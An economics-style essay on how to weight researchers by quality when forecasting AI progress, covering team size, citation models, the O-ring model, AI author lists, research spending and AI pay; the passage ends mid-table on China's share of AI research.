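Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi analyzed 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007). Between 1955 and 2000, the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5, and teams grew in 170 of 171 subfields. Expensive equipment can't be the whole explanation, because the share of mathematics papers with more than one author also rose, from 19% to 57%.

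Papers by teams had 1.7 times as many citations as papers by single authors in 1955, and 2.1 times as many by 2000. Excluding self-citations reduces this advantage by only 5–10%. The change was greatest for the most cited papers. In the 1950s, single authors were more likely than teams to write a paper with an extraordinary number of citations, but by 2000 a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a single author's to reach 1,000 citations.

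Team papers had about four authors on average by then. Four people who each wrote a paper alone would together collect about twice as many citations as a team of four writing one paper. But they would have only about four times a single author's chance of reaching 1,000 citations with a paper, compared with 6.3 times for the team. Teams therefore seem less productive per person when measured by total citations, but more productive when measured by papers that reach 1,000 citations. This comparison is rough because author lists don't show how much time each person spent.

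Teams have grown in AI as well. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that a collaboration index, a measure of authors per paper, rose from 2.5 in 2000–2004 to 4.5 in 2020–2024.

The long decline of solo authorship may have ended. *Return of the solo author* (Matsui, 2026) analysed more than 300 million works in 26 fields and found that the decline stopped or partly reversed around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. This change appeared in 23 fields, including computer science, and was weak or absent in fields that depend on laboratories and large instruments. It also appeared among people who had previously written only with others. Their solo papers stayed close to the subjects of their joint work but covered a narrower range, as one would expect if AI had taken over some of what co-authors used to do.

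A much sharper change came in late 2025, after the release of AI agents that could work on their own for long periods. Contaldi (2026) compared the first nine months of 2026 with the same months of 2025 and found 70% more solo papers and 33% more team papers in mathematics. Experimental particle physics showed no comparable shift. These figures exclude all papers listed under computer science. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) reports that, after adjusting for other differences, papers whose text showed the most AI use had about 21% fewer authors than papers whose text showed none, though people who prefer to work alone may also be more inclined to use AI.

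The main problem with counting researchers is that output per person is no longer constant. In September 2025, 8,267 authors posted 3,945 mathematics papers, or 0.48 papers each. A year later, 13,536 authors posted 8,203, or 0.61 each, a 27% increase in papers per author. Contaldi warns that paper counts in the affected fields are no longer comparable with those from before late 2025. Submission counts also don't indicate whether the additional papers are as good as the earlier ones.

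### Whether teams follow their strongest or weakest members

Equal shares treat a team's output as the sum of its members' work, which is not accurate for every task. *Team Performance* (Bradley and Aguinis, 2022) describes a standard classification of team tasks. In an additive task, the result is the sum of what the members do. In a disjunctive task, it depends on the most competent member, and in a conjunctive task, the least competent member limits it.

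Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones tried to find out which description fits research in *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention* (2019). They used 24 million papers and 3.9 million American patents, and modelled the citations of a joint work as

impact = β × [(a₁^ρ + a₂^ρ + … + aₙ^ρ) / n]^(1/ρ)

Each a is one member's individual impact, roughly the number of citations their work would get if they wrote alone. β is the advantage of working in a team of n people. The rest of the formula is a generalised mean of the members' impacts. When ρ (rho) is 1, it is the ordinary average. Higher values of ρ give more weight to the strongest members, and lower values give more weight to the weakest.

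Suppose a star has an individual impact of 50 and an ordinary researcher has an impact of 5. Here is what the formula gives for two teams of five, leaving out β:

| ρ | Type of mean | One star, four ordinary | Four stars, one ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| +∞ | Maximum | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | Arithmetic | 14 | 41 |
| 0 | Geometric | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 6.1 | 17.9 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 5 | 5 |

Ahmadpoor and Jones could estimate ρ because the same people write with different partners. If a researcher's papers do well with one co-author and badly with another, the difference is evidence about the co-authors and how their impact combines. The estimates were typically close to the harmonic mean, so the less-cited members predicted a team's success better than the most-cited ones. Teams had a substantial advantage over people working alone, but it shrank as the differences between members grew.

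If the harmonic mean is right, a star's contribution depends heavily on the rest of the team. Replacing one of five ordinary researchers with a star raises the team's impact from 5 to 6.1. Replacing the ordinary researcher on a team with four stars raises it from 17.9 to 50. The second gain is nearly 30 times as large, so no single quality weight can describe the star. Under this model, stars also have a good reason to work with one another, and Ahmadpoor and Jones found that people with similar citation records tended to form teams in every field.

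The finding may partly reflect how much work each author did. A famous professor who co-authors a paper with a little-known colleague may have given only a few comments while the colleague did the research, and the paper's citations would then be in line with the colleague's record. Author lists don't show whether this happened or whether the professor worked hard and the colleague held the project back.

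Teamwork doesn't seem to even out the differences between groups. Bradley and Aguinis examined 274 sets of performance data covering 200,825 teams, in areas such as sport, politics and information technology. Only 11% of the distributions followed a bell curve. Among the others, the most common shape by far was a power law with an exponential cutoff, the same formula Smolinsky fitted to Lotka's chemists. A forecaster using quality weights might therefore do better to assign them to whole teams.

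### The O-ring model

A single bad component can ruin an otherwise excellent product. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built an economic model of such work, and named it after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A product requires n tasks, each done by one worker. A worker's quality, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that survives their task on average. Leaving out capital, expected output is

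output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × n × B

where B is output per worker when everyone does their task perfectly.

If a project has 20 tasks and every worker has a quality of 0.99, the project achieves 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of its maximum value. If one worker's quality falls to 0.5 while the other 19 stay at 0.99, the figure drops to 41%. If everyone has a quality of 0.95, it is 36%. Workers who are only 4% better at each task therefore produce 2.3 times as much together. Shockley applied the same arithmetic to eight abilities within one person.

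Kremer assumes that extra people can't make up for poor quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. The model also predicts that good workers will end up working together, as Ahmadpoor and Jones found in science. For example, if two workers of quality 0.9 and two of quality 0.5 pair up by quality, the pairs produce 0.81 and 0.25 of the maximum output, or 1.06 in total. Mixed pairs produce 0.45 each, or 0.90 in total.

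Better workers should also use more capital, because they are less likely to waste it. In machine learning, if a failed training run wastes $100 million of computing, someone who reduces the risk of failure by one percentage point saves $1 million on average, even if their task looks minor.

Much of research depends on the best idea, unlike an O-ring process, in which one serious mistake can ruin the result. If ten people each have an independent 5% chance of finding a better method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40%, and removing one person lowers it only to 37%. A large AI project involves both kinds of work, since a serious mistake by anyone can ruin the final training run. The right weight for a person can therefore change during a project.

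### From eight authors to 3,295

Eight people wrote *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. In a note under their names, they state that they contributed equally and are listed in random order. According to the note, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing the standard design of the time with self-attention, a way of relating the words in a text to one another. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models, and Noam Shazeer proposed several central parts of the mechanism. Others tested variants and wrote much of the code. Dividing credit equally, as the note suggests, gives each person an eighth of the paper, but a forecaster may well want to know more about who had which idea.

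Later reports have far longer author lists. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors, and its report on GPT-4 credited nearly ten times as many. Meta's report on Llama 3 and Google's reports on its Gemini models listed even more. The Chinese company DeepSeek listed fewer people for its V3 model. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) has 3,295 authors, according to Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*.

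| Model | Year of report | Authors or contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 8 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 280 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 2023 | about 1,350 |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | over 500 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | about 200 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | 3,295 |

The number of names listed grew about 400-fold in the eight years from the transformer paper to Gemini 2.5, or more than 110% a year. The number of AI researchers could not plausibly have grown nearly that fast. The increase comes partly from larger projects and partly from companies listing more kinds of people. DeepSeek's list, for example, includes staff who worked on data labelling, business and compliance.

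The lists also include people who did very different amounts of work. Meta defined Llama 3's core contributors as people who worked on it for at least two thirds of the project, and its other contributors as those who worked on it for at least a fifth. If a one-year project had 200 core contributors and 300 others, the 500 people listed could have contributed as few as 193 person-years.

Even the order of names can be meaningless. The initials of the first 43 people on the Gemini 2.5 author list spell "Gemini models can think and get back to you in a flash", so first-author counting would credit the entire model to someone listed first because their first name begins with G.

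### Division of labour and shared computing power

OpenAI's credits for GPT-4 group people by area, such as pretraining, vision, reinforcement learning, evaluation and deployment. In a typical large project, data staff collect text and images and remove duplicates and poor material. Infrastructure engineers keep thousands of chips working together. Training researchers choose the model's design and settings, usually after trying them on smaller models. Evaluation staff test what the model can do and where it fails, and their results influence what the others try next.

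Each group depends on the rest, as in the O-ring model, but good organisation can greatly reduce the damage from mistakes. Meta reported that training of the largest Llama 3 model was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Of these interruptions, 419 were unexpected, mostly because of confirmed or suspected hardware faults. None ruined the model, because engineers had built software that regularly saved training progress and could restart most of the work automatically. Engineers had to intervene substantially only three times, and the system spent over 90% of the period on useful training.

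Researchers in these projects share a limited supply of chips, so an additional person may add little. A simple formula for this is

research output = R^a × C^(1−a)

where R is the number of researchers, C is the computing power available for research, and a lies between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5, ten times as many researchers with the same chips produce only 3.2 times as much. If computing power also grows tenfold, output does too. Growth in headcount then overstates growth in output whenever computing power grows more slowly than staff, and understates it when computing power grows faster.

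Scarce computing power may further limit the value of adding researchers, while making it more valuable to choose experiments well. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and ten of them produce something useful. If the staff already have more proposals than they can test, hiring more people to make proposals adds nothing unless the new proposals are better. But someone whose research taste raises the useful share from 10% to 15% adds as many useful results as a 50% increase in chips would.

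Most researchers have no access to computing on this scale. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected AI preprints from arXiv and counted 12,520 for 2021 and 44,832 for 2025. Academic institutions still produced the largest share, and academics and company researchers wrote together much less often than if authors had mixed at random. A headcount of the field therefore mostly includes people outside the companies that train the largest models. Their ideas may still matter to those companies, but adding an academic to the field contributes to research effort very differently from adding a member to a company's training team.

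### Organisation or direction

Large AI projects resemble industrial production in many ways. They need reliable equipment, clear responsibilities and money, and hardly anyone on a list of 3,295 people can be indispensable. Several companies with mostly different staff have produced models of similar ability within months of one another, much like the multiple discoveries Merton described. On this view, output depends on organisation and computing power, so headcount or budget is a good enough measure.

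The alternative view is that a few people choose the direction and everyone else's work multiplies the value of their choices. Kremer mentions earlier economic models of this kind, in which a manager's skill multiplies the output of their subordinates and better managers supervise more people. Applied to AI research, the formula becomes

research output = D × R^a × C^(1−a)

where D is the quality of the direction. People who stress organisation expect D to differ little between companies, or rivals to copy good choices quickly. People who stress direction expect large and lasting differences.

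If direction matters, an individual's weight should depend on the size of the organisation. Choices that make everyone 10% more productive are worth one extra person in a group of 10, but about 330 in a group of 3,295. A fixed weight of 10 or 50 for an elite researcher could be much too high for a small early laboratory and much too low for a modern company.

Like any other quality weight, D affects growth only if it has changed over time. Direction might have worsened if a few large companies now pursue similar ideas. Small teams tend to open new lines of research, while large ones tend to develop existing lines, even when the same people move between them. But a company with many able candidates can choose its research leaders more carefully than a founder with three colleagues.

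DeepSeek-V3 shows how hard it is to choose between these views. It matched or beat the largest Llama 3 model on most of the tests DeepSeek reported, with fewer than half as many names on its report and about a tenth of the chip-hours. If only headcount and computing power mattered, it should have been considerably worse. But it appeared five months later, when its developers could learn from other people's published work, and the chip-hour figure leaves out earlier experiments. The credit may also belong to many careful engineers rather than to a few people who chose the direction. Direction probably matters more than a simple count of people and chips allows, but one comparison is not enough to estimate a quality weight.

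Departures of research leaders could provide better evidence. If their direction matters, a company should make less progress with the same staff and computing power after they leave, and the decline should last. Researchers would need to compare the company with similar ones that kept their leaders, as Azoulay and colleagues did with scientists who had died. Unlike sudden deaths, resignations often happen because a project is going badly. Leaders can also take their ideas to a rival, in which case the company's decline would exaggerate the loss to the field.

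Another approach would be to follow leaders from project to project, as Ahmadpoor and Jones followed co-authors. If one person's projects at different companies and with different colleagues repeatedly do better than expected from their staff numbers and computing budgets, that person probably deserves the credit. Companies would have to publish who made the main decisions, and even then a leader may direct too few large training runs in a career for researchers to separate skill from luck with much confidence.

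Small experiments are more practical because a company can run hundreds of them. It could give ten teams the same number of people and the same computing power and see how much their results differ. If an average team could match the best team with 20% more computing power, headcounts and budgets would leave out little. If it needed ten times as much, those measures would leave out a great deal, provided the same teams did well again in a second round.

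A company could also test its leaders' choices directly by setting aside some of its chips for a random sample of the proposals they had rejected. If those proposals succeeded about as often as the approved ones, there would be no reason to give the leaders extra weight for choosing between proposals.

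## Research spending and pay as measures of quality

Economists often measure research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. They call the result the number of effective researchers:

effective researchers = research spending / skilled wage

Suppose the skilled wage is $200,000, and a laboratory has nine researchers on that wage and one on $2 million. It spends $3.8 million, so it has 19 effective researchers, and the best-paid person counts as ten. This works only if the wage comes from outside the laboratory. Dividing by the laboratory's own average pay, $380,000, just gives the headcount again:

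| Laboratory of ten people | Spending | Divided by the outside wage | Divided by its own average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on $200,000 | $2.0m | 10 | 10 |
| Nine on $200,000, one on $2 million | $3.8m | 19 | 10 |
| Same nine and one, after a bidding war doubles their pay | $7.6m | 38 | 10 |
| All on $200,000, with $2 million of equipment | $4.0m | 20 | 20 |

Dividing research spending by a wage from outside the field lets the measure reflect researchers' quality, but it also counts some pay rises as extra effort. If a bidding war doubles ten researchers' pay relative to that wage, their measured effort doubles even though they do the same work. Ideally, one would divide each year's spending by that year's pay for a researcher of fixed ability, but nobody publishes that figure.

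### How equipment and computing enter

A review by the economist Matt Clancy, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, describes the number of effective researchers as the number of scientists an industry could employ if it spent its whole research budget on hiring them. In his example, scientists earn $20,000 in 1950 and $80,000 in 2000, while an industry's research spending rises from $20 million to $80 million. The industry therefore has 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If it spends half the money on other things, it employs only 500 scientists.

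The numbers of effective and actual researchers grow at the same rate as long as wages are a constant share of spending. If that share had fallen from a half to a quarter by 2000, the industry would have had only 250 actual scientists but still 1,000 effective ones.

Research spending is divided by wages rather than consumer prices because spending rises as a country gets richer, even if the same fraction of its people do research. Dividing by the wage removes that effect, but the resulting measure doesn't capture improvements in computer chips. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years and chip prices rise in line with wages, one effective researcher's salary will buy 32 times as many transistors after ten years, but spending it on chips will still count as one effective researcher.

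### The effort behind Moore's law

The best-known use of the measure is in Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017; final version 2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* measures research productivity as growth per effective researcher, with Moore's law as its main example. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, which is growth of 35% a year. To count effective researchers, the paper adds up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divides by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. There were 18 times as many effective researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so each contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

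The 18-fold increase depends on which research is counted. Many of these firms also work on other things, and only 8% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors by 2010, down from 75% in 1970. Weighting each firm's budget by the share of its patents that are for semiconductors reduces the increase to 8-fold, and a broader definition of the relevant research raises it to 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold increase, because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

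For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues used national statistics on investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but also includes films, music and books. The number of effective researchers increased 23-fold between the 1930s and 2000–2014, or 4.3% a year. The economy's efficiency grew no faster than before, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

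Bloom and colleagues argue that their measure, effective researchers, already allows for declining talent. If firms hire the best researchers first, later recruits will earn less and add less to spending. This is one reason they don't also correct for diminishing returns by raising effort to a power λ below 1. With a λ of 3/4, the 18-fold increase in effort would shrink to about 9-fold. A forecaster who uses effective researchers and also picks a low λ to allow for weaker recruits would be correcting for talent twice.

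Bloom and colleagues allow for talent by dividing research spending by graduate wages, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the average graduate may become less able as more people go to college. Graduate wages would then rise too slowly, and the estimated number of effective researchers would rise too fast. If average graduate ability had fallen by a fifth since 1971, for example, the true increase in effective researchers behind Moore's law would be 14-fold. If researchers' ability had also fallen by a fifth, their pay relative to other graduates wouldn't have changed, and the measure would show none of the decline. That seems a real possibility, since Ekerdt and Wu attribute most of the fall in researchers' ability to the expansion of college education. Bloom and colleagues also tried dividing spending by national income per person, with similar results.

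### Critics who dispute the output

An essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that ideas are as easy to find as ever but harder to sell. It relies on work by the economist Teresa Fort and colleagues, who compared firms' research spending with their patents. The average firm's patents per research dollar have risen by about 50% since 1977, although the data vary too much to be sure of any increase. Breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, have tripled per dollar. Yet the stock market values the average patent less than it used to. The essay concludes that innovative firms now have more trouble winning customers from established ones.

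Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas too, because firms can patent more without becoming more inventive. But the argument hardly matters for measuring research input, because Fort and colleagues also use research spending as the input and disagree only about what it produced.

The 18-fold and 4.3% figures for growth in research effort also don't depend on how progress is measured, which is disputed. American corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year between 1980 and 2008, with roughly constant research. Clancy explains that this is a constant amount but a falling percentage, so whether research became less productive depends on whether you think constant research should raise yields by a constant amount or a constant percentage.

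### Effective researchers at an AI company

For a modern AI company, the measure mostly reflects spending on computing. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that figure for staff costs in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 per person per month. The research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs in the same quarter at $9.9 billion. For the skilled wage, we can use $183,000 a year, the average for American software developers in the private sector according to *AI Developers for $100 Million?* in Barron's.

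| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Cost | Effective researchers |
|---|---|---|
| About 5,300 employees | $1.7bn | 37,000 |
| Computing and infrastructure | $9.9bn | 216,000 |

These numbers overstate research spending, since many employees do other jobs and much of the computing serves customers. But even if only a fifth of the computing were for research, that fifth would cost more than the entire staff.

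Growth in spending has the same problem. Anthropic's computing costs in the first nine months of 2026 were 4.3 times what they had been a year earlier. Measured by that part of the budget, the number of effective researchers would have more than quadrupled, regardless of any change in the number or ability of the people. The increase can't serve as a quality weight, though it may fairly describe how much more research the company can do. A forecaster who already counts computation as a separate input, as Davidson does in some versions of his model, would be counting it twice.

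Dividing only the payroll by the outside wage avoids this. Each Anthropic employee then counts as seven developers. Whether that weight is sensible depends on why AI companies pay so much.

### What AI researchers earn

If employers compete for staff and can judge them well, each person should earn roughly what they add to the employer's revenue. A researcher who earns 50 times as much as a colleague would then deserve 50 times the weight. Unlike citations, pay would also reflect help given to others and work that never appears in a paper.

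In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was recruiting researchers for a new "superintelligence" laboratory. The Star's *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages* (2025) reports that he offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had recently co-founded a startup, about $125 million over four years. Newser's *Bidding Wars for AI's Top Talent Would Make an NBA Star Blush* reports that when this offer failed, Zuckerberg doubled it to $250 million, with up to $100 million in the first year, and Deitke accepted. Both accounts come from the *New York Times*.

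Larger figures are less certain. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* repeats a *Wired* report of packages worth up to $300 million over four years, which a Meta spokesperson called false. 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, describes an offer to Andrew Tulloch that could have reached $1.5 billion if he received top bonuses and Meta's shares did very well. Tulloch turned it down, joined Meta months later on undisclosed terms, and announced his departure in September 2026.

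Employees of leading AI companies earn far less than this on average, but far more than other developers. OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million each in stock in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

| Person or group | Pay per year | Multiple of the average developer |
|---|---|---|
| Average US private-sector developer | $183,000 | 1 |
| Best-paid developer in the same survey | $1.1m | 6 |
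| Average Anthropic employee, 2026 | $1.3m | 7 |
| Average OpenAI employee, 2025, stock only | $1.5m | 8 |
| Matt Deitke | $62.5m | 342 |

Deitke's package is therefore about 40 to 50 times what an average employee gets at OpenAI or Anthropic. China has a similar gap. In 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, recruiters and staff describe pay levels at the large Chinese companies. A typical researcher who trains models earns 2–3 million yuan a year. The most sought-after new graduates, a few dozen per company, get 5 million or more. Ten to twenty well-known people at each large company earn over 10 million, and a handful at the top can get 100 million, about 40 times the typical figure.

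We can turn this ladder into quality weights for an imaginary company. The number of typical researchers is an assumption:

| Group | People | Yuan per year | Weight | People × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very top | 5 | 100m | 40 | 200 |
| Well-known researchers | 15 | 10m | 4 | 60 |
| Top graduates | 50 | 5m | 2 | 100 |
| Typical researchers | 500 | 2.5m | 1 | 500 |
| Total | 570 | | | 860 |

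The five people at the top account for 23% of the company's weighted effort, but the average weight is only 1.5.

### Pay that rises without ability

Pay can be a reasonable guide to which researchers are better at a given moment but useless for comparing researchers from different years. DeepMind's staff cost about $345,000 each around 2014, and top AI pay had reached $500,000 by 2017, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Deitke's $62.5 million a year is 125 times the 2017 figure, but the best researchers of 2025 were surely not 125 times as able as those of 2017, the year of the transformer paper.

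Ordinary pay has jumped too. 华尔街见闻 reports that doctoral students working as interns in China earned about 10,000 yuan a month two years ago, and that those on the most important projects can now earn that in two days. One researcher's salary rose from 1 million to 3 million yuan when he changed employers. This does not mean he became three times as productive.

So a forecaster can't measure growth in quality-weighted effort by dividing the AI industry's payroll by a general wage. Pay ratios within a single year are more promising, but they also have problems.

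### Rivals, recipes and chips

Companies compete for customers, so a company also benefits from keeping a researcher away from a rival. Suppose a researcher would add $30 million to the profits of whichever of two companies hired them and cost the other $20 million in lost business. Each company is $50 million better off employing the researcher than watching them join the rival, so bidding could push the researcher's pay up to $50 million, even though the two companies together gain only $10 million from the researcher's work.

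The Chinese commentator 宁明亮 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, argues that this is how AI companies now set top pay. On this view, the extra money is attached to whichever job is currently the industry's bottleneck, so a researcher's pay will fall if the bottleneck moves, even though their ability hasn't changed. The argument is plausible, but it rests mostly on recruiters' accounts and a comparison of budgets, and he doesn't estimate how much of the pay is defensive.

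Employers also pay for what people know. Chinese researchers use the word "recipe" for a model's size, its mixture of data, the order of its training and many small tricks. A company that hires someone who knows a rival's recipe can avoid many expensive failures. 华尔街见闻 gives the example of Zhou Chang, who had worked on models that handle images and text at Alibaba. He moved to ByteDance in 2024 for a salary in the tens of millions of yuan, and soon helped it catch up in that area. This was worth a great deal to ByteDance but less to AI as a whole, because Alibaba had already learned much of what he knew.

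Some of this scarcity also reflects limited access to chips more than limited talent. One recruiter says only about 200 people in China can lead the training of a large model. Learning to do this requires access to thousands of chips, which few companies have, so many others may be just as good if they get the chance.

A larger computing budget also makes the same skill more valuable. A researcher who makes training 1% more efficient saves $500,000 at a laboratory that spends $50 million on computing, and $100 million at one that spends $10 billion. Most of the second saving comes from the size of the budget. If a forecast already includes computing as an input, the researcher's weight should reflect the 1% efficiency gain rather than the dollars saved.

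Employers pay star researchers partly because they attract other people. A former DeepMind recruiter, speaking to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), compared signing a big name to signing a star quarterback, since both draw in more talent. This benefits the employer more than the field, as it does when university departments hire stars.

Companies that people are less keen to join have to offer higher pay. 宁明亮 cites a data provider's figures showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, while the number of researchers at Anthropic grew by about 150%. Meta was trying to catch up with its competitors when it made its huge offers, so some of the money was probably compensation for joining a company that was behind.

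### Stock, luck and small salaries

Most of the largest packages consist of shares, whose value depends on how the whole company does. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), Anthropic's employee stock awards were worth about $43.9 million per worker at the price of its 2026 share offering, or 240 times a developer's yearly pay, before subtracting what staff must pay to exercise their options. Much of that value must reflect the company's growth since it made the awards. Like successful startup founders' equity, it measures the company's later success, so a forecaster would do better to use the awards' value on the day the company granted them.

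Pay can also greatly understate a person's quality. Fortune reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has no equity in the company and a salary of $76,000. Weighted by pay, he would count as two fifths of an average developer. Pay also understates the quality of academics, to a lesser degree, because many accept lower salaries in exchange for the freedom to choose their own research.

### The superstar effect

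Pay could greatly exaggerate differences in skill even without secrets or rivalry over customers. In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why the best performers in some professions earn so much more than those who are nearly as good. As with Kremer's chefs, quantity can't replace quality, and a recording lets the best performer serve an enormous audience at little extra cost. Nearly everyone therefore buys from the best performer, even if the others are only slightly worse.

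In AI research, a large computing budget turns a small difference in ability into a large difference in pay, as recordings do for musicians. Suppose one researcher is 2% better than another, and two projects would be worth $10 billion and $1 billion with the weaker researcher in charge. The better researcher would add 2% to the value of either project, which is $200 million on the large one and $20 million on the small one. The large project will therefore outbid the small one, and the better researcher will earn between $20 million and $200 million more than the other. If the weaker researcher earns $1 million, the better one earns between 21 and 201 times as much.

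A quality weight of 21 would be a serious mistake here, because the large project would lose 2% of its value if the better researcher left and the other took it over. Pay still ranks the two correctly, but the ratio of their pay reflects the sizes of their projects more than their abilities.

Under Rosen's explanation, the gap between top and ordinary pay should widen as projects grow, even if nobody's ability changes. The rise in top AI pay since 2017 fits this well. It also fits defensive bidding, since companies have more to lose in a bigger market. The reported pay packages are too few and too uncertain to tell the two explanations apart, but pay records from inside one company would help. If a researcher's pay rises sharply on moving to a project with more computing, while their record of successful experiments stays the same, the extra pay should not count towards their quality weight.

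For a large company, it may not matter much which explanation is right. Suppose the five best-paid people in the imaginary Chinese company should each have a weight of 4 instead of 40. The company's weighted effort would fall by 21%, from 860 to 680. For a laboratory that consisted only of those five people, the same correction would remove 90% of the effort.

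## Counting elite AI researchers by conference papers and citations

We can check whether the average quality of AI researchers has changed by counting the whole field and its elite at several dates and comparing their growth rates. But the size of the elite depends on how it is defined, and some definitions determine the result regardless of the data.

### The size of the whole field

Davidson's preferred growth rate of 11.4% a year came from counts of peer-reviewed AI papers, and newer data show somewhat slower growth. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, or growth of 8.8% a year. The increase in the final year was only 6.3%. The field may not have slowed down, because the two series come from different databases and the newer one covers only English-language computer science publications.

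Both series also depend on what counts as AI. By 2024, AI made up 41% of computer science publications. Someone who has analysed medical images for 20 years can enter these statistics just by switching to machine learning.

Counting preprints gives a much higher growth rate. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, the number of AI papers on arXiv rose more than twentyfold between 2010 and 2019, or about 40% a year. Part of this increase came from existing researchers who started posting their papers online before peer review, so the preprint count greatly overstates growth in the number of researchers.

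Conference attendance gave Davidson his highest rate, 21% a year. The major conferences that Stanford HAI tracks had 101,120 attendees in 2025, about a quarter of them at NeurIPS, one of the most selective. This total includes online attendees and counts people once for each conference they attend. Many attendees do no research. As early as 2018, IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* described conferences as "frenzied meat markets for corporate recruiters".

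Counting authors should work better, since it counts people directly. Davidson used a figure of 22,400 from the Canadian startup Element AI, which in 2019 published a count of everyone with a paper at a leading AI conference in 2018. VentureBeat (2019) reports that this was 19% more than in 2017 and 36% more than in 2015. The increase since 2015 averages 10.8% a year, close to the growth rate of papers.

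However, totals from different surveys are not comparable. Element AI (2019) covered 21 conferences, up from three the year before. In 2017 the company estimated that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide could build machine-learning systems, while Tencent estimated that there were 200,000 to 300,000 researchers and practitioners. The number of people calling themselves AI professionals on LinkedIn rose by 66% in about a year, probably because the label had become more attractive.

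Comparing old and new counts that use different definitions produces even larger jumps. Element AI counted 10,295 people in the United States, according to Analytics India Magazine. For 2025, Stanford HAI reports 220,520 American "AI authors and inventors", using data from a company that also looks for people who release datasets and models. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the American field grew 21-fold in seven years, or 55% a year. Most of that increase must come from the broader definition. Stanford HAI also lists about 523,000 people across 21 countries, but it leaves out China, so its data can't supply a world total.

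Only the figures for published papers and conference authors measure roughly the same thing from one year to the next. They suggest that the field grew by about 9% to 11% a year up to 2024, which is reasonably close to the rate Davidson chose.

### Rules for choosing an elite

The loosest rule counts anyone who has published at a top venue. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* does this with NeurIPS. The conference accepts roughly a fifth to a quarter of submissions, so MacroPolo treats NeurIPS authors as the top 20% of the field and also picks out a narrower tier of about 2%. These percentages are shares of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, and most AI researchers never submit anything there, so NeurIPS authors are probably less than 20% of the field.

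A stricter version requires several top-venue papers within a few years. This excludes students whose names appear once on a supervisor's paper, but the count depends on how much everyone publishes. Under Lotka's inverse-square law, about 1,350 of 10,000 authors have at least five papers. If all 10,000 wrote 27% more papers, as mathematicians recently did in a single year, those with four would also reach five, and the elite would grow to about 1,700 with no new researchers.

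Other rules use prizes or the few papers that a conference selects for talks. Their advantage is that a committee has judged the work rather than just counted it. But a conference can hold only a limited number of talks, and the number of prizes hardly changes from year to year.

Citation thresholds, such as 1,000 citations or an h-index of 40, come closest to measuring influence, but they get easier to reach if citations become more common. This can happen because papers cite more earlier work, larger teams put each researcher's name on more papers, or the field grows faster. For example, if every paper cites 20 papers from the previous year, the average paper gets 22 citations when the field grows by 10% a year and 28 when it grows by 40%.

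To see how much the rule matters, suppose a field grows from 1,000 to 10,000 researchers while the mix of talent stays the same and everyone's citations rise by 50%. At the start, 1% of researchers pass a fixed citation threshold. If citations follow a power law with a tail exponent of 2, the 50% rise multiplies that share by 1.5², to 2.25%.

| Rule | Elite in a field of 1,000 | Elite in a field of 10,000 | Growth |
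|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by citations | 100 | 1,000 | 10-fold |
| Winners of 20 yearly prizes | 20 | 20 | none |
| Above a fixed number of citations | 10 | 225 | 22.5-fold |

The mix of talent hasn't changed, so the elite grew tenfold. The first rule gives this answer, but only because a fixed share of authors always grows as fast as the total. It would have given the same answer if all 9,000 newcomers had lacked talent. Counting prizes makes the elite appear to shrink from 2% of the field to 0.2%, while the citation threshold makes researchers appear more than twice as likely to be excellent as before.

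### China's share under different rules

China's place in AI research shows the same problem with real data. Here are four estimates for 2018:

| Measure | China's share |
|---|---|
| AI papers from Chinese institutions | 28% |
| NeurIPS papers in a broad upper tier, by researchers born in China | about 25% |
| Authors at 21 leading conferences who worked in China | 11% |
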